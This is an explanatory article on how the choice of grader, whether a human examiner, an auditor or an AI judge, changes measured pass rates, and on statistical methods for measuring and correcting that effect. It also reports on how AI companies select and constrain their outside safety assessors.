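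The same distinction applies to AI graders that debate an output before voting. Their agreement after the debate is weak evidence that another set of graders would have reached the same verdict.

### One marker or two

Exams with a fixed pass mark resemble AI evaluations more closely than conferences and grants do, because in principle every candidate can pass. A strict examiner can therefore lower the pass rate, and exams often use a second marker as a safeguard. Data on how many candidates a second marker moves across the pass mark are hard to find, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

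Suppose candidates' true marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 50. Each marker is fair on average but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5. Perfect marking would pass 84% of candidates, a single marker passes about 81%, and the average of two markers passes about 83%. Adding the second marker barely changes the pass rate, but it changes the result for about seven candidates in every hundred, with four going from fail to pass and three from pass to fail.

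A difference in strictness affects the pass rate more. If the second marker is also four points harsher than the first, the average mark falls by two points and the pass rate drops to about 77%. Adding the second marker then makes the pass rate less accurate, even though it reduces the random error in each candidate's mark.

Examiner A marked the three disputed answers in the mock Thai bar examination far more harshly than Examiners B and C did. With a pass mark of 5 out of 10 for each answer, all three pass if B marks alone or if B's marks are averaged with C's, but all three fail if B's marks are averaged with A's. These three answers alone would lower the pass rate on the set of 15 by 20 percentage points, so the effect of double marking depends heavily on who the second marker is.

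Examiners can disagree about practical skills too. In *A randomized controlled pilot trial*, two examiners independently watched nearly all of 22 medical students examine a patient's legs and thyroid. They agreed on the student's overall performance about 80% of the time for the legs and 95% for the thyroid. Only eight students had two examiners for a third task, taking a diabetes patient's history, and the examiners agreed on seven of them. The groups were very small, and the examiners were not making pass/fail decisions.

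Examination boards use the second mark in different ways. *The undergraduate external examination process and the perceptions of examiners* compares five university physiotherapy departments in South Africa. Four average the examiners' separate marks, and one lets the examiners discuss the candidate and agree on a single mark. When marks are far apart, two departments ask the examiners to talk and settle on marks in the same category, such as both pass or both fail.

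When two examiners disagree about whether a candidate passes and their marks are averaged, the mark further from the pass mark determines the result. If they discuss the case instead, the more persuasive or more senior examiner might decide. A pass rate from double marking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how disagreements are resolved.

Another approach is to spread each candidate's work over many examiners. In the recorded consultation test for new family doctors in the UK, one examiner was reassured that 26 examiners assess each trainee, according to *Examiner perceptions of the MRCGP recorded consultation assessment for general practice licensing*. If examiners' strictness typically varies by four points, the average strictness of 26 randomly chosen examiners varies by only about 0.8 (4 ÷ √26), so no candidate is likely to get a panel much stricter than average. But averaging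 can't help if the examiners as a group are too strict, and some examiners in the study worried that they had received too little calibration to apply a common standard.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Auditors often depend on the people they judge for their income, while conference reviewers and examiners usually do not. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

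Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors in the treatment group were randomly assigned to plants and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements (back-checks), so an auditor who filed a false report might be caught.

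Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher. The new arrangement made their reports more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants that they falsely reported as compliant. The plants responded by polluting less.

In AI evaluation terms, the old auditors had low specificity, meaning they passed many plants that should have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of plants comply, and auditors pass all of them along with 70% of the rest. Reported compliance is then 82%. If better incentives cut the false-pass rate to 10%, reported compliance falls to 46%. If plants then clean up and true compliance rises to 50%, reported compliance rises to 55%. Someone who looked only at the reports would think pollution control had become much worse since the old audits, when it had improved.

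Reports that cluster just below a limit suggest that auditors may be lying, but do not prove it. A plant that cleans up only as much as the law requires would have accurate readings just below the limit. An independent measurement is needed to tell whether the reports are accurate. An AI evaluator who finds many scores barely above the cut-off can likewise have another grader check a sample of them.

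The experiment is relevant because it changed who chose and paid the grader while the pollution standard stayed the same. In courts and conferences, graders mostly differ in opinion or strictness, but the auditors in Gujarat had a reason to give the wrong answer. Adding more auditors would not have helped if the plant had chosen and paid all of them, because each would have had the same incentive to pass it.

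Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the main comparison can't show how much each would have achieved alone.

### Who chooses the assessors of AI companies

The leading AI companies still choose their own outside assessors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Assessors in Anthropic's lowest access tier need its approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants assessors who own no stake in the company and do not depend on it financially.

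In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

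Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to this degree of control and points out that OpenAI can also choose which employees some assessors speak to. The company has legitimate reasons to screen people who will see its confidential information, but the same power could let it avoid assessors it expects to be strict.

These arrangements remove some of the financial pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced, but the company still chooses the grader, and even an unpaid assessor may want to be invited back. The Gujarat experiment cannot show how much selection alone matters, because it changed payment and selection together.

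No data yet show whether the new arrangements affect assessment results. Transluce's six-week pilot was not due to start until early December 2026. Assessors chosen by a company can disagree with it in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That review was part of a separate project that began before the October arrangement, as an Anthropic co-founder explains in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

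We can't tell from one disagreement how often a different assessor would have reached a harsher verdict. That would require a study closer to the Gujarat design, in which a third party assigns some assessors, companies choose the others, and researchers compare the two groups' findings.

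## How to measure the effect of the grader

To measure the effect of the grader, an evaluator can have every grader judge every AI output, which statisticians call a crossed design. Since the graders all see the same outputs, a difference in their pass rates can't come from one grader getting better outputs than another.

### Setting up a crossed design

1. Freeze the outputs. Every grader should judge the same saved files. If the system answers the tasks again for each grader, some of the difference in pass rates will come from the new answers.

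2. Fix the rubric, the prompt, the cut-off and the rule for unreadable verdicts, and record the exact version of each AI grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which tested 12 AI graders on student essays, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. Sunkavalli had every grader score 12 fixed essays three times during the study to catch changes of this kind.

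3. Hide which system produced each output. If graders compare two answers, show each pair in both orders.

4. Have every grader judge every output separately. For a panel, keep each member's own verdict as well as the panel's.

5. Repeat some judgments to measure how consistent each grader is. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI graders judge 4,000 pairs of answers, and 500 of the pairs two more times. The share of repeated pairs with the same result all three times ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on the grader. It's worth checking that the repeats are real. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, discovered that the service relaying requests to the AI models had returned saved copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made every grader look perfectly consistent.

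6. Choose the main comparison in advance. Six graders form 15 pairs, and an evaluator who reports only the pair with the largest gap will usually exaggerate the effect. Han and Kim froze their hypotheses, prompt, sample and analysis code before they collected their main results. They did later drop one of six planned graders, for logistical reasons but after seeing some of the results, and they disclosed this.

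### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether replacing a single AI grader with a panel would change the pass rate. Both judge the same 400 outputs. The single grader passes 240 (60%) and the panel passes 212 (53%).

| | Panel passes | Panel fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grader passes | 196 | 44 | 240 |
| Single grader fails | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 212 | 188 | 400 |

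The gap of 7 percentage points comes entirely from the 60 outputs on which the two disagree. Write b for the 44 outputs that pass only with the single grader, c for the 16 that pass only with the panel, and n for all 400. The gap is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is:

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

This comes to 1.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap, from about 3.3 to 10.7 points.

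McNemar's test asks whether a gap this large could easily arise by chance. If the grader and the panel had the same underlying pass rate, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test compares the actual split with an even one:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = 28 ÷ √60 ≈ 3.6

Chance alone would produce a z this far from zero about three times in 10,000, so the panel is almost certainly stricter on outputs like these.

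When there are few disagreements, the choice of test version can change the result. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios. It found the traditional exact test too cautious and recommends either the simple formula above or a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. If all five of five disagreements go the same way, the exact p-value is 0.063 and the mid-p value is 0.031, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 limit.

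*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared human and AI judges on sets of at most eight audio clips. An analysis that treated the judges as independent found significant differences in 7 of 48 comparisons, but only 2 remained under the exact McNemar test, which pairs the judges' verdicts on each clip. Those two are also weak evidence, because 48 tests at the 5% level can produce about two false positives.

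### What pairing adds

If an evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the two pass rates as coming from separate sets of 400 outputs, the standard error would be 3.5 points. The interval would run from about 0.1 to 13.9 points, nearly twice as wide as with pairing. Matching the precision of the paired analysis would then take about 3.4 times as many outputs.

How much pairing reduces the number of questions needed depends on how often the two verdicts match. The same mathematics applies to comparing two AI models that have answered the same questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) studied 40 such comparisons and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

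Kotawala's formula can also help an evaluator plan a study. If d is the share of outputs on which two graders disagree, an 80% chance of detecting a given gap at the 5% level requires:

outputs needed ≈ 7.84 × (d − gap²) ÷ gap²

If the graders disagree on 15% of outputs, as in the example, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 460 outputs, a 3-point gap about 1,300, and a 2-point gap about 2,900.

These calculations assume that the outputs are independent. Suppose the 400 outputs are four attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the differences between the grader's and the panel's verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 within a task. The variance of the gap is then 1 + (3 × 0.3) = 1.9 times as large, and the interval widens to about 1.9–12.1 points. A common solution is to resample whole tasks instead of single outputs when estimating the interval. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a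 study of AI-written clinical notes, resampled whole consultations because notes from the same consultation share a transcript.

The table also can't show whether the gap comes from voting or from using different models, but the panel members' separate verdicts can. If the three members would pass 52%, 54% and 56% of the outputs on their own, their average is 54%, so six of the seven points come from the choice of models and one from combining their votes.

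### Why agreement doesn't measure the gap

Many studies report how often two graders agree. In the example they agree on 340 of 400 outputs, or 85%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who passed 60% and 53% of outputs at random would both pass an output 31.8% of the time and both fail it 18.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 50.6%. If the graders actually agree on 85% of outputs, kappa is (0.85 − 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506), or about 0.70. Researchers often describe that as substantial agreement, even though the pass rates differ by seven points.

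Neither figure depends much on the direction of the disagreements. In the next table, the 340 agreements stay the same and the direction of the 60 disagreements varies.

| Pass only with the grader | Pass only with the panel | Agreement | Kappa | Gap in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 85% | 0.69 | 0 points |
| 44 | 16 | 85% | 0.70 | 7 points |
| 60 | 0 | 85% | 0.70 | 15 points |

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes", but 0.77 when they were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". Two graders could therefore look much less reliable on an easy benchmark than on a hard one, even if they disagreed equally often on both.

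Correlations also don't measure differences in strictness. Sunkavalli's 12 graders scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. With a hypothetical pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would pass under the human score but fail under Amazon's Nova Lite, and 1% would do the opposite. Nova Lite's pass rate would therefore be about 55 percentage points below the human one.

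Some statistics need only one grader and no reference judgments, but they can't isolate the grader's effect. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and error-free verdicts on the same answers, even though Haiku had wrongly credited 10.4% of the items missing from the answers. KR-20 also depends heavily on how varied the answers are. In Zhu's simulations, changing the set of answers moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 while the grader's error rate stayed the same.

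### Comparing many graders

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more graders. Let k be the number of graders, C the number of outputs that a given grader passes, R the number of graders that pass a given output, and T the total number of passes. The symbol Σ means a sum over all graders or all outputs.

Q = (k − 1) × (k × ΣC² − T²) ÷ (k × T − ΣR²)

If all the graders have the same underlying pass rate, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With three graders, for example, Q would exceed 5.99 about 5% of the time. With two graders, Q equals the square of McNemar's z, which is about 13.1 in the worked example.

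A large Q shows that at least one grader differs but not which one. To find out which, an evaluator can run McNemar tests on pairs of graders, using a stricter significance level to account for the number of tests. Q detects only net changes. Using the Q test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found significant effects of the model and the prompt but not of reasoning effort, where the changes in verdicts largely canceled out.

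Logistic regression can estimate the size of each grader's effect while allowing for differences between systems and outputs. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail:

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader + system + output + (grader × system)

The grader term is positive for a lenient grader and negative for a strict one. The system term reflects how good a system's outputs are on average, and the output term reflects how much better or worse one output is than that average. Since each output comes from only one system, analysts usually model the output terms as random variation around the system's average. The last term allows a grader to be unusually strict or lenient with a particular system.

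In the worked example, a version without the last term estimates the difference between the single grader and the panel as ln(44 ÷ 16), or about 1.0. An output with a 50% chance of passing with the single grader has a 27% chance with the panel, and a 95% chance falls to 87%. The overall pass rates differ by only seven percentage points because most outputs are clear passes or clear fails.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a Bayesian version of this approach developed at UK AISI. For scores from 1 to 10, the model also estimates the boundaries between neighboring scores. In one example with simulated data, a standard agreement statistic was below zero, suggesting strong disagreement among the graders. Agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness.

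Regression and McNemar's test should usually lead to the same conclusion when they address the same question. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways to reduce AI graders' biases on 400 paired items, used both and got closely matching results.

The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to compare examiners. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and AI ratings of summaries on a five-level scale:

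log-odds of level c + 1 rather than level c = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

Each summary has a quality, each grader has a severity and each criterion has a difficulty, since high marks may be harder to earn on some criteria than on others. The threshold measures how hard it is to move from level c to the next level. Pass/fail verdicts have only one threshold.

The study fits the model to human and AI raters separately. Each fit has its own zero point, so the results can show which AI raters are strictest but not, by themselves, whether AI raters are stricter than people. Sunkavalli put all 12 AI graders on one scale with the human scores as zero, and the graders' severities spanned 2.7 log-odds units.

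A Rasch model gives each grader a single severity, which may not describe the grader well. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch models to ratings of hateful comments, treats a poor fit as information about the graders, the items or the quality being measured, whereas someone using ordinary regression might add terms until the model fits. For example, a grader might be harsh only with long answers, and averaging its severity over all answers would hide this.

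### When strictness depends on the system

A grader that is equally strict with every system lowers all the pass rates but keeps the ranking. If the difference between graders varies from system to system, which statisticians call a grader-by-system interaction, the ranking can change. Suppose systems A and B each produced 200 of the 400 outputs in the example. Both versions of the panel below pass 212 outputs in total.

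| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Single grader | 63% | 57% |
| Panel, uniform shift | 56% | 50% |
| Panel, with an interaction | 51% | 55% |

With the uniform shift, both systems lose 7 points and A stays ahead. With the interaction, A loses 12 points and B loses 2, so B moves into first place. The size of the interaction is the difference between these two losses, which is 10 points.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an overall gap. Suppose 30 of A's outputs pass only with the single grader and 6 pass only with the panel, while for B the counts are 14 and 10. The 95% interval for the interaction is then about 3 to 17 percentage points. This is good evidence that changing the grader affects the two systems differently, but B's four-point lead with the panel could easily be due to chance.

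An interaction between grader and system in percentage points does not prove favoritism, because a grader that is equally strict with every output on the log-odds scale lowers the pass rate by more points for a system with many borderline outputs than for one whose outputs nearly always pass. Comparing graders on the same system, as Awuni and colleagues did for model families, avoids mistaking a system's quality for favoritism, but the evaluator still has to choose whether to measure the effect in log-odds or percentage points.

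Several studies have found that different graders rank the same AI systems differently. Han and Kim ranked nine systems using people's votes and five AI graders. They compared each AI grader's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The grader with the highest value ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people, while the one with the lowest, GPT-6 Luna, ordered 15 differently.

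Random errors can reorder systems, so a changed ranking alone does not prove an interaction between grader and system. With only nine systems, every τ in the study was within the range random disagreement could produce. Luna favored Anthropic's systems much more than human voters did, which was clearer evidence of an interaction.

Ayyagari ran a similar check on 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held every time Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its judgments, but only eight held with every grader used to test them. Repeating one grader's judgments therefore understated how much the results could change with a different grader.

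Strictness may also vary with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli's AI graders scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is an artifact, because some essays with very high human marks got them by luck, and a second grader will tend to score those lower. To check for this, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two human raters each, sorting the essays by one rater's marks and comparing the AI graders with the other's. The pattern held in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

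### How many graders and outputs to add

Generalizability theory helps an evaluator decide whether to add more tasks, graders or repeats. Educational researchers use it to split the variation in scores into sources, such as differences between examiners. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, applies it to human and AI raters of a Chinese language exam.

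Anand uses the theory to compare AI systems. Suppose every system attempts the same t tasks and the same g graders judge each answer r times. The variance of the error in a system's average score, relative to the other systems, is:

error variance = V₁ ÷ t + V₂ ÷ g + V₃ ÷ (t × g) + V₄ ÷ (t × g × r)

- V₁ is variation from systems doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks.
- V₂ is variation from grader-by-system interactions.
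- V₃ is variation specific to a combination of system, task and grader.
- V₄ is variation between repeated judgments.

The generalizability coefficient is the variance due to true differences between systems, divided by that variance plus the error variance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for 0.8. Adding tasks reduces every source of error except V₂, which shrinks only when the evaluator adds graders, so using a single grader limits reliability no matter how many tasks there are.

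This formula leaves out graders' general strictness because it affects all systems equally. An evaluator who compares one system's pass rate with a fixed threshold has to add variation in task difficulty and the variance in strictness divided by the number of graders. The table gives a simplified example in which the standard deviation is 40 percentage points for tasks, 6 for graders' general strictness and 4 for grader-by-system interactions.

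| Design | Verdicts per system | Typical error relative to other systems | Typical error against a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grader, 400 tasks | 400 | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 1 grader, 1,600 tasks | 1,600 | 4.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 4 graders, 400 tasks | 1,600 | 2.8 points | 4.1 points |

The last two designs need the same number of verdicts, but adding graders helps much more than adding tasks. If the graders barely differed, adding tasks would be better.

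Anand measured these sources of variation by having nine AI graders score answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the coefficient could not exceed 0.60 with one grader. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 graders.

The scoring method had a large effect on how many graders were needed. In a matched comparison, using MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers reduced the number from 18 to 3. When graders chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores, one grader was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so an evaluator using this method has to present each pair of answers in both orders.

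Sunkavalli's results show that repeating the same grader helps much less than adding different graders. The variances reported for the Brazilian essays imply that one grader's score for an essay typically differs by about 98 points from the average that many such graders would give. Averaging three scores from the same grader reduces this difference to 92 points, while averaging one score from each of three graders reduces it to 57. Even the average of many graders could be wrong, since 11 of the 12 graders scored the essays lower than people did.

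### These graders or graders in general

The worked example supports a conclusion about only one grader and one panel. To claim that panels are generally stricter than single graders, an evaluator would need to test many of both. The sample size would then be the number of graders and panels, not the 400 outputs.

The pass rates in *BenGER*, from 58% to 88%, show how six graders differed on one set of answers. If those graders were a random sample of all suitable AI graders, the average pass rate across all such graders would probably be between 57% and 81%, and a seventh grader could plausibly give any pass rate from 37% to 100%. Grading more answers would hardly narrow these ranges. Because the six graders were not a random sample, even these wide ranges could be misleading.

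Results about AI graders also depend on which graders are included. Anand's nine graders included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the limit for one grader on MT-Bench rose from 0.60 to 0.80, and the number of graders needed fell from 25 to 5. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies which graders the figure is meant to represent.

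Agreement from a second company's model does not show that a result holds for graders in general. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of systems for which human votes showed a clear winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each chose the same winner as the human voters in 22 pairs, but both were wrong on the same remaining pair, so requiring them to agree removed no mistakes. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7 of them. Requiring Luna to agree with either of the other two models removed most of its mistakes, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

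### When a crossed design costs too much

Human experts may not have time to each judge every output. Each output can instead be assigned to one grader at random, as immigration courts reportedly did with most asylum cases. A computer should make the assignments, preferably randomizing separately for each AI system and type of task so that every grader gets a similar mix. If graders choose their own outputs, or the most experienced grader gets the difficult ones, differences between the outputs can look like differences in the graders' strictness.

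Random assignment saves money only if less precision is acceptable. The crossed comparison in the worked example used 800 verdicts, counting each panel decision as one. Random assignment would need about 2,700 verdicts to match its precision, with 1,350 outputs going to the single grader and another 1,350 to the panel.

Partial overlap requires fewer verdicts than a fully crossed design and still lets the evaluator compare experts. If six experts each judge all 600 outputs, the evaluator needs 3,600 verdicts. If two experts judge each output and every pair of experts shares 40 outputs, the evaluator needs only 1,200 verdicts, 200 from each expert. The evaluator can then use a regression or Rasch model to compare any two experts through the outputs they share and the outputs each shares with the other four.

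The overlap between graders' assignments has to connect all the graders. If three experts judge only system A and the other three judge only system B, no statistical model can separate the systems' effect on pass rates from the experts' effect.

### Testing for no difference

An evaluator can use an equivalence test to show that a cheaper grader gives the same pass rate as the current one. The test checks whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter. A McNemar test that finds no significant difference is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a real gap.

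To test whether two graders are equivalent, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest gap in pass rates that would still count as equivalent, such as three percentage points. With the usual method, two one-sided tests, the evaluator can conclude at the 5% level that the graders are equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the gap is inside the margin. Suppose that 33 of 400 outputs pass only with the old grader and 27 pass only with the new one. The gap is 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant under McNemar's test (z is about 0.8). But the 90% interval runs from −1.7 to 4.7, so the graders could be equivalent or could differ by more than three points. If the graders disagreed on 15% of outputs and there were no true gap, the evaluator would need about 1,400 outputs for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

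The margin should depend on how the pass rate will be used. Dubois and colleagues mention a common default of 0.18 on the log-odds scale, which would raise an output's chance of passing from 50% to about 54.5%. That increase may be negligible in a rough comparison of systems but not for a model close to a safety threshold.

Sunkavalli tested whether agreement with human scores stayed the same, within 0.02 on weighted kappa, across five changes of model version. None of the five passed this equivalence test. In four cases, the 90% interval showed that agreement had changed. In the fifth, from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the interval ran from −0.013 to 0.030, so the data established neither a change nor equivalence. However, Llama 4 scored the essays 71 points lower on average, so equivalent agreement would not have meant an equivalent pass rate.

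## Correcting a pass rate against human judgments

When experts can judge only some of the outputs, an evaluator can use their verdicts to correct an AI grader's pass rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the grader's error rates from the experts' verdicts and adjusts the pass rate for them. Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' pass rate and uses the AI grader's verdicts to make it more precise. Both methods assume the experts' verdicts are correct.

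### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The correction comes from the pass-rate formula for a single grader. With p for the observed pass rate and θ for the true rate, that formula can be written as:

p = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI graders. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of outputs, the corrected rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%. When METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, it made the same correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. For a panel, the correction should use the error rates of the combined verdict, not each member's.

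The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well a grader separates good outputs from bad ones. If J is 0, the grader passes both equally often and no correction is possible. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies errors in the other figures. A one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 10 points when J is 0.1. The formula can also give impossible pass rates. The grader in the example passes about 30% of bad outputs, so an observed rate of 25% gives a corrected rate of −8%, which Lee and colleagues would replace with 0.

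### How many human verdicts it takes

The two error rates come from a calibration set, a group of outputs that both the experts and the AI grader have judged. Both rates are estimates from a sample, so the uncertainty in the corrected rate has three sources:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the AI grader judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each group, which makes the interval more reliable.)

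Suppose the grader in the example judges 1,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 40% to 60%. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 57% to 63% and miss the true rate of 50%. Even if the AI grader judged an unlimited number of outputs, the corrected interval would narrow only to 41–59%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

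The mix of good and bad outputs in the calibration set also matters. When most outputs are bad, errors in the specificity do more harm, so the evaluator should spend more of the experts' time on bad outputs. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for a fixed number of human verdicts:

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1 ÷ p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

With the same grader, the rule allocates 200 human verdicts to about 150 bad outputs and 50 good ones if the observed pass rate is 36%, and to about 50 bad and 150 good if it is 84%. A pilot with about ten good and ten bad outputs gives initial estimates of the error rates. The rule is easiest to follow with outputs that experts have already judged, because nobody knows in advance which new outputs are good.

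### When human grading alone is better

The experts could instead judge 200 random outputs from the system under test, and the evaluator could report the pass rate from the experts' judgments without using the AI grader. If the true rate is 50%, the 95% interval would run from about 43% to 57%. That is narrower than the corrected interval in the example, so using the AI grader there makes the estimate less precise.

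Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human grading alone, assuming a large calibration set and unlimited AI verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |

None of the seven AI graders tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers.

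Correcting each system's score can also make a correct ranking wrong. In 100 trials on Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues ranked six models, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. Correction raised the share of trials with a perfect ranking from 0% to 37% when Gemini 3 Flash was the grader, but lowered it from 86% to 46% when GPT-4.1 was, because noise from the small calibration set added more error than the correction removed by reducing bias. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, correction raised the share for GPT-4.1 from 61% to 75%.

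### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids dividing by J. Experts judge a random sample of the outputs, and the AI grader judges both the sample and the rest. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that controls how much the AI verdicts count:

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (AI grader's pass rate on the rest − AI grader's pass rate on the sample)

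Suppose the experts pass 52% of a sample of 200 outputs, while the AI grader passes 63% of the sample and 60% of the other 1,000 outputs. The AI verdicts suggest that the sample happened to be slightly better than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 52%. The estimate is 49% with λ = 1, as in the original version of PPI, and 50.4% with λ = 0.52, which is about the best weight for this grader. A consistently lenient grader does not bias the estimate, because its leniency raises both of its pass rates equally and so cancels out.

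PPI++ estimates the best weight for the AI verdicts from the data. If the verdicts are uninformative, the weight approaches 0 and the result approaches the experts' own pass rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that, in large samples, using the AI verdicts never makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them.

The next table compares the methods for the same grader, with 200 human verdicts, 1,000 other outputs and a true rate of 50%.

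| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.3 points |
| Experts alone | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that for pass/fail verdicts and large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. They also tested the methods on three Chatbot Arena matchups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

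An interval of 76 points is too wide to be useful, but PPI++ may not have gained anything from the AI graders. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the standard formula those votes alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The graders were weak on this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI graders' scores for occupational tasks with workers' own labels and also found no consistent gain. The AI scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' labels, so they could improve precision by only about 4% at most. In the worked example, where the grader is much better, PPI++ narrows the interval by 17%.

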